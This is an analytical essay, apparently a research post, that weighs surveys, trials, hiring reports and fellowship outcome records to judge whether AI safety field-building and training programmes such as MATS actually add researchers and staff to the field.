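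Rose also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% contradicted themselves. They left an organisation, book or group out of their top four influences of any kind, but later ranked it above one they had included. Small differences between programmes therefore mean little. Larger ones may be real, but they were smaller than expected. Rose and Zabel had thought that a few programmes might have had over 100 times as much influence as the rest, but the highest scorer on the list had about 40 times as much as the lowest.

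### The 2023 survey

The second survey had 329 respondents. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 82 of them (25%) named a university group among their top four influences without prompting, 66 (20%) named 80,000 Hours and 38 (12%) named an effective altruism conference. Answers other than programmes were also common. Thirty-seven people, almost as many as named a conference, named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential author on the dangers of AI.

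Bergal cautions that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and that people may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data.

The sampling could matter a lot. Suppose only 10% of people in the field would name a university group. If one respondent in six came from the groups' own lists of former members, and all of them named one, the survey result would be 25%.

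Most of the influences also date from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting. MATS is now one of the team's biggest grantees, but only six respondents named it, so the survey provides very little evidence about whether the money now going to it is well spent.

Some respondents worked at field-building organisations, and the 25% figure combines them with researchers. Anyone worried about a meta trap would want separate figures for people in direct work and in meta work, which Coefficient could produce from its existing data.

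### Why success stories are not enough

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose acknowledges the main weakness of the 2020 results, which is that they are "primarily data about success stories" and include very little about people who started towards this work and then turned away.

Suppose 40 students at a university would go into AI safety if it had no group. Someone starts a group, which puts off 10 of them and persuades 15 others. In a survey, all 45 students who enter the field might name the group as an important influence, but it has added only five people. If it had put off 20, the field would have lost five people overall, and all 35 who entered could still praise the group.

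A group can also be important to someone without being necessary. A respondent who names four influences may have needed all of them or none. The 2020 survey asked whether something else would have had a similar effect, but none of Rose's four measures of influence uses those answers.

People can also give programmes too little credit. On one of Rose's measures, conversations with particular people received about 30% of the credit that went to organisations, writings, groups and people. Some respondents probably met those people through a conference or student group that got no credit for the introduction.

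Even a perfect account of how someone entered the field would not show what they achieved there. Open Philanthropy tried to allow for this by asking advisers to estimate the expected value of each respondent's career, then giving more weight to the answers of people with higher estimates. One adviser scored all 217 respondents, including many they did not know, and others corrected the scores where they disagreed. Rose stressed that the scores were guesses. The advisers were also close to the funder, and they made their predictions before most of the respondents had done much of their work.

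Bergal's testimonials have the same limits. She asked people whose work she thinks is valuable how they came to do it, and calls the selection "to some extent cherry-picked". Of the nine people she quotes, two work at Coefficient, one directs MATS and another works on field-building projects.

The strongest claim comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research after concluding that nobody was testing AI models for the kind of deception that worried him most. He told Bergal that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop his ideas and found his first colleagues. He should know where he met his colleagues, so this is better evidence than a vague statement that a programme was inspiring. But MATS did not bring him into the field, since he had been preparing for AI safety work from his first week at university in 2015, when someone handed him the book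 *Superintelligence*. He also cannot know whether he would have started a similar organisation a year later without MATS, or what his staff would have done if Apollo had not existed.

Together, the surveys and testimonials are strong evidence that field-building influences at least some people. They do not show how many people a recruiter adds who would not otherwise have joined, which is a necessary input to the growth models.

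### Randomised trials of careers advice

Estimating that number requires finding out what happens to similar people who do not get the programme. In *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), 80,000 Hours counted 107 changes of career plan over three years, admitted that its evidence might be biased, and said it might run a randomised trial. It still relies on self-reports to advertise its advice, stating in *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* that 76% of the people it has advised said they changed their plans to something with a higher impact. People who ask for careers advice are often about to change plans anyway, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar people change their plans without the advice.

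Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work in animal advocacy, ran two such trials and published them in *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*. One tested a single call of about an hour with an adviser. The charity invited 68 of the 134 applicants at random and told the rest it could not offer them a call. The other trial tested a nine-week online course in the same way, inviting 161 of 321 applicants. In both, the charity registered its plans in advance and surveyed people six months after they applied.

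It found no effect on attitudes in either trial, but the other measures looked better for people it had invited. It called this tentative evidence that both services worked, though it had predicted larger effects. The research organisation Rethink Priorities analysed the same data with different methods and found differences about as large, but none was statistically significant.

Both trials were small. Suppose 20% of the people who did not get a call found a relevant job. With about 67 people in each group, a trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if the calls raise that share to about 42%. An hour of advice could be well worth giving even if its effect were much smaller than that.

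Missing replies were a more serious problem, as a commenter emphasised, because more people dropped out of the control group than out of the invited group. If each group had 100 people and 20 in each changed their plans, the service would have had no effect. But suppose 80 of the invited people replied, including all 20 who changed, while only 60 of the control group replied, including 10 who changed. The charity would then see rates of 25% and 17%, and the service would appear to work.

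The charity partly avoided this by looking up people's jobs on LinkedIn 7 to 13 months after they applied, which did not depend on their replies. The charity found these results promising too, but it had to judge which jobs counted, and most people had not had long enough to change careers. The commenter suggested repeating this later, with the jobs rated by someone who did not know who had received the service.

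For its estimates from 2022 onwards, Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) used interviews instead of randomised trials. It interviewed people who had taken the course and then found a job in the field, and judged how much of the credit it deserved. It estimated that the course had done about as much good as creating five excellent candidates from nothing and placing each in an average job. Interviews are cheaper than trials, and they let a charity serve everyone who applies. But they have the same problem as success stories, because the charity interviews only people who got jobs.

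### Accepted and narrowly rejected applicants

A programme that does not want to reject applicants at random can compare those it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. If the two groups were similar when they applied, later differences between them are probably due to the programme.

Leaf, which helps talented British teenagers explore how to do good, used a comparison group to evaluate its 2023 residential fellowship, which had 755 applicants. In *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, Leaf's director describes comparing accepted and narrowly rejected applicants after three months, adjusting statistically for differences between them. He found some evidence of positive changes, but called the results "disappointing" given the cost and decided to stop prioritising residential programmes. The public summary does not give the size of the changes, and three months is too short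 to see effects on a teenager's career, so the results don't rule out a lasting effect.

The comparison does cast doubt on self-reports. In a later online programme, students reported changing their university and career plans about as often as the residential fellows had. If the residential fellows reported these changes even though the comparison gave disappointing results, similar reports from the online students are weak evidence that the online programme worked. The online programme was much cheaper, though, so it could be a better use of money even if it changed fewer minds. Leaf has since expanded its online programmes, partly because most participants say their career plans changed.

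Leaf has also found a way to record what happens without its help at one step in the chain. It referred 43 graduates to a research programme for teenagers run by another organisation, Non-Trivial. Twenty had not applied there, and 23 had applied but been unsuccessful until they did well at Leaf. Non-Trivial had already turned down the 23, so Leaf does not have to ask them to imagine whether they would have got in without it. But if the number of places was fixed, each of them took a place from another student, and the gain was only the difference between the two.

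### Whether organisers can pick the right people

Yale's effective altruism group tested whether its interviews identified the students who would become most involved. For years it had admitted only about 15 people at a time to its introductory fellowship, a discussion programme, and had advised other groups to be selective too. It compared interview scores with later engagement for four whole cohorts in 2019 and 2020. The correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, where 1 would mean that the scores ranked people perfectly and 0 that they were useless.

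The organisers withdrew their advice to be selective. Commenters thought this conclusion went too far, because the organisers had compared only people who had scored well enough to get in. Among professional basketball players, height has little to do with pay, but teams are still right to look for tall players. The organisers answered that during some terms they had admitted most interviewees. They could not usefully include rejected applicants in the comparison, because only about three ever became involved, and all of them had reapplied and completed the fellowship.

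The samples were also tiny. For every cohort, the 95% confidence interval included correlations of 0.5 or more, which would make the scores quite useful. Combining the four cohorts narrows the interval to roughly −0.4 to 0.3. So a strong relationship seems unlikely among the students Yale admitted, but the scores may still have screened out unsuitable applicants.

Engagement is also a doubtful measure of success. Yale's organisers ranked becoming president of the group highest, followed by joining its executive team. A former fellow who went straight into AI safety research and stopped coming to events would rank near the bottom. Club Club would do very well by this measure. The organisers chose engagement because it was easy to observe and many of their most engaged members had gone on to careers they considered valuable.

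The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics repeated the exercise. Its total scores had no simple correlation with engagement either, though the group found that the totals predicted how well people took part in discussions. Higher writing scores were associated with less engagement. A commenter on the results suggested that the scores might be measuring something other than what the organisers intended.

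Research fellowships can measure outcomes with mentors' ratings, which are much closer to the purpose of the programme than attendance at events is. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* sets out to test which parts of an application predict how mentors rate a fellow's research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. However, mentors can rate only the people MATS admits.

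### A trial for AI safety programmes

Very little evidence with a comparison group has turned up, and none of it is about AI safety programmes. A search for earlier studies of this kind of careers advice, made for the animal advocacy trials, found only loosely related ones. This sort of help can be randomised, though. *Applying to International Opportunity* (Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen, 2026) describes a trial of mentoring and financial help for high-achieving Africans applying to graduate school abroad.

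A fellowship could admit its strongest applicants, reject those who are clearly unsuitable and choose among the rest by lottery. If organisers cannot tell which borderline applicants will do best, as Yale's results suggest, a lottery should select about as well as they would. Two years later, someone could look up the jobs of everyone in the lottery, and researchers could rate their work, all without knowing who had won. The comparison would account for people who left the field and people who would have entered it anyway, and it would roughly measure what each person achieved.

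Suppose 5% of the applicants who lose the lottery work in AI safety two years later, and the fellowship raises this to 10% for those who win. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single fellowship is big enough to do this in one round. But if the field's research fellowships filled a fifth of this year's 2,000 or more places by lottery, they would have at least 400 winners, and Coefficient funds enough of the field to organise a trial like this.

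The hardest problem is that applicants who lose one lottery may join another fellowship. If half of them do, and it helps them just as much, 7.5% of the losers will end up in the field, and the trial will need about 2,000 people in each group. The smaller difference between winners and losers would still be the right one for a funder deciding whether to keep a particular fellowship open, because closing it would send some of its applicants elsewhere, but it would understate what all the fellowships achieve together. To estimate their combined effect, the fellowships would have to share one lottery and ask the losers to wait a year, which some good applicants would probably refuse to do.

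University groups need a different design, because a group affects students who never apply for anything. A funder could list universities that lack an AI safety group, start groups at a random half of them and wait two years before starting the rest. It would then count how many students from each university applied to research fellowships, whether or not they had joined a group. The count would also reflect any students a group had put off. Rose's results suggest choosing the universities carefully, since the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of all the influence respondents attributed to groups. One or two such universities could decide the outcome of a small trial.

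## Hiring evidence: who becomes a field-builder and what they need to know

In accounts from 2025 and 2026, AI safety employers mostly say they find plenty of would-be researchers but struggle to hire anyone to run programmes. This is the opposite of what one version of the meta trap predicts, which is that capable people without technical training will drift into recruiting others because recruiting is easier to start than direct work. AI safety is a good place to check this prediction because much of its direct work is research that requires mathematics or programming.

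### The suspicion about student groups

The complaint about the meta trap began with student groups. Wildeford imagined groups that told their members to start more groups, and others described groups that found it easier to organise talks than to do direct work. Some groups' measures of success could encourage them to put movement-building ahead of direct work. For example, organisers scored higher on Yale's measure of engagement by training a successor than by sending a student to a research laboratory.

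In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation described the typical route into field-building as running a strong university group and then hoping that a field-building organisation will hire you. A student who takes this route gets a job by being good at recruitment.

A few people's careers partly fit the prediction. Rachel Weinberg told Bergal that she decided research did not interest her, worked as a web developer, and later founded The Curve, a conference for people who disagree about AI. Ryan Kidd applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations before he joined the pilot of MATS. He sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and has helped to lead it since late 2022. But Kidd was doing a physics doctorate at the time, so he did not lack technical training. Another person took what was meant to be a one-year break from research to run an organisation, and found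 they enjoyed running it more than research and were good at it.

Career changes like these are a loss to the movement only if the person would have achieved more in direct work. Someone who leaves research because she is better at running a fellowship has made a sensible choice. The prediction is about a broad pattern, which should be visible in hiring. If many capable people were drifting into recruitment, field-building organisations would have plenty of good applicants, and the students who run groups would mostly want to continue.

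### What employers report

Kairos and Constellation reported that a research role often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A role for a programme manager or other generalist often attracts hundreds of applicants, but at most five meet the core requirements of general competence, strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, and sometimes none do. The two organisations based this on their own hiring, two years of running training programmes and conversations with about 30 senior people in the field.

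Training programmes add few field-builders. Kairos and Constellation estimated that only 5 to 10 field-building generalists a year are hired from Kairos's Pathfinder programme for university organisers and the field-building places on Constellation's Astra Fellowship. Later in the year, Kairos alone was hiring for ten roles, which could use up a whole year's supply, though not all of them needed someone from a training programme. Kairos had doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six.

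Most group organisers do not want to stay in field-building either. The great majority of people in Pathfinder intend to become researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, gives two reasons: organisers usually study computer science or something close to it, and technical jobs tend to pay better. It adds that more organisers are now considering field-building because of Kairos's efforts.

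Research also has more prestige than field-building. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that training programmes and start-up incubators have low status compared with the research organisations they helped to build. A commenter on Bergal's post thought that people avoid field-building because they feel "it's not a real career" and worry about what would happen if their project failed. The commenter thought this worry was mistaken for people with enough ability, and suggested that Coefficient Giving insure them by paying $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to anyone who tried field-building, failed and could not find another decent job.

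Such insurance could be fairly cheap. Suppose 20 people try field-building and ten fail. Nine of the ten find a new job after four months and one never does. At $3,500 a month, the insurance would cost $336,000, or about $17,000 for each person who tried.

### The pull towards research

In August 2025 Chris Clay argued that AI safety training focuses too narrowly on research. He had finished a selective Non-Trivial fellowship for teenagers, then spent six months applying to other fellowships without success. After researching the question for about 30 hours and talking to people around the field, he counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of which were for people who did not want to be researchers. Each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants.

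Clay thought this harmed the field in several ways. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship may be outstanding at government work or advocacy, but never enters the field. People who do get in learn that research is the approved way to help, even if they would be better at something else. An aspiring researcher can also show employers a completed fellowship as proof of commitment, while an experienced manager from a technology company has no equivalent.

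Suppose the field admits only the top 5% of applicants by research ability and later chooses its managers from among them. If research ability and management ability were unrelated, it would have rejected 95% of the best managers. If the two were correlated, it would have rejected fewer, but still a large share unless the correlation was very strong.

A commenter with a lot of hiring experience disagreed with part of this. Clay had compared a MATS graduate promoted to manage researchers with a manager who had a business degree and discovered AI safety in mid-career. The commenter would choose the MATS graduate, because an organisation can teach a researcher to manage adequately but cannot teach the other candidate enough technical knowledge to set good priorities. A mathematician and former civil servant agreed with the commenter, and recalled once teaching mathematics to non-technical staff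 at an effective altruist organisation, all of whom dropped out.

This is a good reason to prefer researchers for jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but it applies much less to jobs like running conferences or managing a course's admissions. The commenter was also comparing only two candidates, and added that the real answer was to find better candidates.

Kairos and Constellation think research fellowships take people who are open to different careers and steer them into research. They say more people aimed for non-research jobs before research programmes expanded, some other ways into the field disappeared, and people became anxious that little time was left before very powerful AI. The commenters of 2015 and 2016 may have been right about their own movement, because direct work was hard for a student to start then. AI safety now has a series of courses and fellowships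 that lead to direct work.

### How much the shortage proves

Several of the people reporting a shortage of generalists would benefit if others believed them. Kairos and Constellation reported the shortage in the announcement inviting applications to their new programme for generalists. Constellation lists finding people and placing them in jobs first among its four strategies. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* comes from someone who had been in the field for four months and had trained as a field-builder on the Astra Fellowship. Clay was looking for collaborators to work on the problem. However, Kairos runs SPAR, a large research training programme, so it also has some interest in claiming that researchers are scarce.

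Much of the evidence is also private. Kairos and Constellation did not name the organisations whose hiring they described, because they had not asked permission. The review relies partly on five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff, and its author warned that most of its public information comes from a few people and organisations.

Two professionals who were trying to enter the field investigated more systematically. They contacted about 20 organisations, completed seven interviews and received one written reply. Several participants said advertising generalist posts had not worked well and they mostly hired through personal connections. But the leader of a small, established research organisation said finding generalists was not among its main problems, because it had filled its last vacancy through a referral. The interviewers had expected to find a shortage and said this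 might have influenced them.

Their follow-up, *New talent is coming to AI safety*, adds 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals who were seriously trying to join the field. Most had come forward after reading the first set of findings, so people who had found it hard to get in were probably more likely to take part. Even so, the interviews and the hundreds of applications for each post together show that plenty of people want this work, though employers complain that too few of them are suitable.

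A shortage of recruiters also does not show that a movement needs more recruiting. If every branch of Club Club had money to open two more branches, Club Club would always be short of organisers. Kairos has ten vacancies partly because a funder has given it money to grow. A research organisation's failure to find a chief of staff is better evidence of need, since its researchers may be doing the administration themselves. The review suggests that a good head of operations could let such an organisation take on several more researchers. Kairos and Constellation's figures for non-research posts combine vacancies at field-building groups with those at technical and policy organisations. Separate figures would show how much of the shortage affects direct work.

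The hiring reports are strong evidence against the idea that large numbers of able people are now drifting into field-building careers. They are weaker evidence about student groups, because a student can spend two years running a group and still intend to become a researcher. If each of the hundred or so organisers in Pathfinder works ten hours a week for a 15-week semester, they spend 15,000 hours in total, or about seven and a half years of full-time work. Those who would otherwise have done research lose research time, even if none of them ever takes a job in recruitment.

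### Hard and soft operations

The size of the shortage depends on what an employer requires. Kairos and Constellation distinguish "hard" operations, such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft" operations, such as managing programmes or developing staff. An organisation can usually hire an accountant who knows nothing about AI safety. They argue that a programme manager needs to understand the field and care about its mission, or she will miss opportunities an insider would notice.

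An example from Apollo Research fits this distinction. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a panel announcement, describes how Joping Chai became Apollo's people and operations manager after working in consulting, online retail and Singapore's public service. She came from outside the AI safety community, and at least part of her job is in human resources.

For soft operations, people disagree about how long it takes to learn enough about the field. Suppose 60 good managers apply to run a fellowship, but only three of them know the field well. If an outsider can learn what she needs in six weeks, the employer can consider all 60 and train the one it hires, but if learning takes two years, it can consider only the three.

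Several interviewees thought an experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety to work in the field within weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One described a senior person with no background in AI safety who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. Interviewees disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, and another thought management experience mattered more.

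A commenter who had run a small AI safety organisation in Australia and New Zealand suspected that people who said "weeks" had low standards. The commenter thought worldviews in AI safety differ so much that someone who has learned a short summary of each wrongly thinks they understand them. An employer could hire an outsider for a narrow job and never promote them, but another organisation might later give that person a job they were not suited to.

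Both sides may be right about different jobs. Someone who arranges travel and rooms for a fellowship can quickly learn the relevant facts about AI safety, but someone who decides which research areas it should cover has to judge disputes between researchers, and a wrong decision could affect a whole cohort. An employer who combines these duties in one post will need a rare candidate, and might do better to split the post.

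The review also claims that there are almost no groups of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. Commenters found this hard to believe. One pointed out that the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation founded more than a century ago, has about four million members and chapters in every state. The same commenter added that religious, labour and voter registration movements employ many thousands of organisers. The author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no common job title or professional community. That is a reason to search harder rather than to rule them out, though a union organiser's experience would help more with running groups than with deciding what their members should work on.

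### Whether field-builders should have done research

A researcher who had worked on field-building argued on the forum LessWrong that people should try research before they recruit others to it. On this view, field-builders need "skin in the game", meaning that they should have experienced the kind of failure they expose others to, such as seeing a research idea fail or spending a year on something they could not explain to anyone. Otherwise, the people they recruit suffer the consequences of their mistakes, and nobody corrects the mistakes.

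The researcher's main evidence came from people who had taken BlueDot's AI safety course two or three years earlier. Some came away believing that a series of courses would eventually make them researchers, then found it very hard to get into MATS or a similar programme. A few gave up on AI safety. Some people who did get into MATS were also unsure what to do afterwards. Recent graduates of introductory programmes seemed to have the same problem in 2026. This evidence is from a few conversations, so it does not show how many graduates get stuck.

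Low acceptance rates make the complaint plausible, however. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts them below 3% for many research fellowships. Someone with a 3% chance at each of five fellowships has a 14% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions are independent. They probably aren't, because the same weaknesses would count against her each time, so a typical applicant's chance is likely to be lower.

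A course organiser could tell students this without having done research. She could also contact graduates a year later, find out how many are stuck and change the course or its advertising. Personal experience makes the problem easier to imagine, but a successful researcher may underestimate how hard it is for other people to enter the field. The argument shows that field-builders need to find out what happens to the people they recruit, and doing research is only one way to do that.

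Research experience matters more when a field-builder has to decide which research is promising. The LessWrong researcher cited Principles of Intelligence as a good example. Its founders wanted to bring ideas from other disciplines into AI safety, and because they did research themselves, they could judge which visiting researchers had good plans. The LessWrong researcher disclosed a bias from having worked on similar research and met people from the organisation.

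Field-builders who cannot judge research can leave the choice to mentors, as MATS and SPAR largely do. The LessWrong researcher worried that this would send too many people in the directions that established researchers, including those at AI companies, already favour. The argument relied on a theorem by the social scientist Scott Page about groups that average their members' guesses:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses.

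Suppose the true answer is 10. If two people guess 6 and 8, their average is 7 and its squared error is 9. If they guess 6 and 12, each person is as accurate as before, but the average is 9 and its squared error is only 1. Disagreement helps because their errors partly cancel out.

The theorem is correct but supports the conclusion only loosely, because research groups do not average their results. A field can make progress if one of ten unusual projects succeeds and the other nine fail. That is also a reason for variety, but its value depends on how promising the unusual projects are, so a field-builder would still need to know enough to avoid funding only bad ones.

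The researcher advised field-builders to spend six months on unusual research before returning to their work, and advised people starting an incubator to found an organisation first. For someone who then spends three years in field-building, the six months of research would take up a seventh of her time. She would probably also need a supervisor, and MATS found in interviews that experienced mentors are scarce. The research could be worthwhile for the person who chooses a fellowship's research areas, but it is too much to ask of everyone who runs its events.

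Bergal, by contrast, looks for field-builders with some combination of initiative, social skill, operational ability and good communication, and thinks running programmes and events relies mainly on the first three. The review says a good research manager need not be a great researcher. Neither view makes knowledge of the field unnecessary. The review also says field-builders need a kind of judgement people cannot get from reading groups, and its author found the move from effective altruist organising to AI safety "long and bumpy".

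Someone can gain such judgement by working alongside researchers as well as by doing research. Another commenter, writing about attempts to improve how a community reasons, thought that most projects by dedicated community-builders fail because they don't solve a problem in a way that suits the people involved. The commenter preferred that people in the field try a solution among themselves first and expand it only if it worked. A programme manager could do something similar by testing a new workshop on a research organisation's staff before offering it to hundreds of students.

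### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation responded to the shortage with the Generator Residency, a programme in Berkeley that gives generalists a project to run. The first round lasted from 15 June to 28 August 2026 and had 27 residents, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. In the opening weeks, residents were to develop proposals and meet researchers, then choose a project to carry out alone or in a small group. Experienced generalists and researchers mentored them, and some residents could continue for another three months.

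The residency offered $6,000 a month, housing, travel and project funding. Three months of stipends for 27 people would cost $486,000 before other expenses. Participants would also get evidence of their abilities to show employers. Organisations are reluctant to try out inexperienced people in operations, because a mistake with visas or payroll does more damage than a failed experiment by a junior researcher.

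The organisers hope that most residents who look for jobs will have full-time roles at impactful organisations within 12 months of finishing the programme. They have not published placement figures, and the 12 months do not end until August 2027. If 20 residents look for work and 11 find such roles, the programme will have met its goal and produced more hires than the organisers estimate all existing field-building programmes produce in a year. But people able enough to win a place might have found these jobs anyway.

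The residents' projects are an early result. Some residents worked as chiefs of staff at new or growing organisations, and others built tools for researchers. Several did more field-building, including support for university groups and a directory of potential hires. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton set up Lateral Workshop, a free three-day programme for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. The residency's funders therefore pay to train people who run a workshop for people who may later take jobs in the field, the kind of long chain Wildeford warned about.

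Two more training programmes came out of the residency, according to cleverhack's online directory, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive is for technical people moving into policy. Both recruit for specific kinds of work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis that found nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, and reports that very few programmes teach them. M3's organisers can find out within a year or so whether their fellows have taken security jobs, and can ask employers how well the fellows do the work.

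## Research fellowships: what their outcome records show

Research fellowships should find it easier than most meta organisations to learn whether they are working. When a fellowship ends, other researchers can read the fellows' work, mentors have formed an opinion of them, and employers decide whether to hire them. These judgements come from people who do object-level work, so a fellowship whose fellows could not do research would soon have trouble attracting mentors.

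### From application to placement at MATS

MATS chooses its mentors first, so researchers' opinions shape a cohort before any fellow joins. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people offered to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, though MATS expected to accept only 80 fellows. MATS wanted to choose mentors based on what experts with different views of the field thought of each research direction.

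*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's data, describes how fellows got into the summer 2026 programme. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened the applications and then scored the remaining ones against set criteria. A companion analysis of alumni gives the formula for applicants who wanted to do experimental research:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

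About 600 of these applicants then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers. Some mentors set their own tests. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd of MATS described the one set by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Applicants spend ten hours investigating how a model works internally and then present their findings, which is close to what a fellow would do for him.

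Fellows then work for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. For summer 2026, MATS offered them a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for at least another six months, which gives mentors more time to judge them.

Mentors also rate their fellows, so MATS can check whether it selects well. In three cohorts, applicants with higher scores on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but among those who got in, the scores had almost no correlation with the mentors' ratings. *MATS fellow selection* recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Without mentors' ratings to check the test against, a meta organisation could have kept using it for years.

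This comparison has the same weakness as the one at Yale, because nobody rated the rejected applicants. The ratings are also fairly crude. They averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts, and mentors who gave a fellow a high mark for one quality usually gave high marks for the rest.

### What became of the fellows

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (limiting the damage that a misaligned AI system could do). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

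MATS added the first two groups to get 78%, but only people in the first had been hired by an employer. The independent researchers may have a funder or may be living on savings. In the same survey, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. So at most about 25 of the 72 had accepted a job offer after applying, though some people may have found work without a formal application.

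About 85 alumni did not answer, which could also affect the result. If they were half as likely as those who answered to be doing alignment research, the true figure would be 57% instead of 78%.

Results for a later group depend heavily on how success is defined. MATS published a retrospective on its 36-fellow spring 2024 extension, with employment figures as of December 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% worked at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22% were taking PhDs and 17% had not found employment. Employers may have hired many of them since, but at that point they had not hired most of the 61%.

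MATS now gives higher figures. It writes that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. In the podcast interview, Kidd applied the 80% to all 446 fellows so far and spoke of permanent jobs, before adding that some were independent researchers with grants. If 300 of the 446 had finished before 2025, for example, the written claim would cover 240 people and the spoken one 357. The written claim is safer to use because recent alumni have had less time to find work.

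The research is easier to check. By early 2026, fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, or about 49 per paper. MATS also reports an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers had at least 37 citations each. Other researchers evidently use this work. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that MATS had been involved in a huge amount of research he was happy existed. He is not neutral, since Redwood has hired at least one MATS fellow, but he reads the research and has seen fellows at work.

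### Other programmes' records

Most other programmes publish less. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave the full cost of each outcome.

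LASR Labs states in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Its cohorts have 12 to 16 people, and in a cohort of 14, one person's outcome changes the rate by about seven percentage points. In an appeal for donations, the Talos Fellowship gives a placement rate of 70%, or 58 of 83 alumni. Neither had published a report explaining its figure. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, claims that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define these roles or state how many graduates it counted.

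These percentages cannot be used to rank the programmes. A fellowship that admits people who are already well qualified should place more of them than a course for beginners, even if the beginners gain more from their course. One programme may also count a grant or a PhD as a placement while another counts only jobs. Chris Clay gathered more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that these profiles also suggest a figure of about 80%, though Clay gave several reasons not to rely on it.

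AI Safety Camp was the most open programme in the audit and one of the least funded, spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. It was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish all of it. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so participants who seemed to make a big advance may not have needed the camp to do so.

Thomas-Walters concluded that the programmes with the most money shared the fewest details. Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. This may well explain the pattern, but other donors cannot use unpublished investigations, and neither can applicants deciding whether a fellowship is worth a summer.

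The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs short training programmes, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. ML4Good also said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

### What fellows would have done otherwise

In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters thought this might be the survey's most important result. People who would do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS's record may mostly reflect whom it admits.

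MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort what they might have done that winter instead of the programme, and they could give more than one answer. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor, at 24%, followed by a non-alignment job at a technology company, at 21%. Only 13% mentioned alignment research with a mentor. For many fellows, then, the programme replaced either unsupervised research or other work, at least for a few months.

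Fellows' own estimates of what MATS added are vague. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That 78% could include both a fellow who saw a 20% chance that her paper depended on MATS and one who saw a 90% chance. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which is easier to produce alone than a conference paper.

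Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and does not need to be the only reason they get there. He cited the survey, in which 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months. Speed is a sensible goal if there is little time left. But saying that MATS speeds up careers is a smaller claim than saying that it creates a new one for each fellow placed, and readers who see only the 80% figure will probably assume the larger claim.

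Even if a fellow could not have got a job without the fellowship, it may not have added a researcher to the field, because the employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows get jobs, and 40 of them would have got those jobs anyway. If employers would have filled 30 of the other 40 posts with equally good people, the fellowship has added ten researchers.

In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents said the programme had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé and 21 said it had given them a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a better résumé may only move one applicant ahead of another, although a commenter on the audit pointed out that it also saves employers the effort of assessing people themselves.

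The answer depends on whether the jobs would otherwise go unfilled. In the podcast interview, Kidd said that hiring managers have money and a clear need for staff but find applicants not good enough. But Kairos and Constellation reported that research roles often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Both accounts can be right if dozens of people could do the job under close supervision but few could do it independently.

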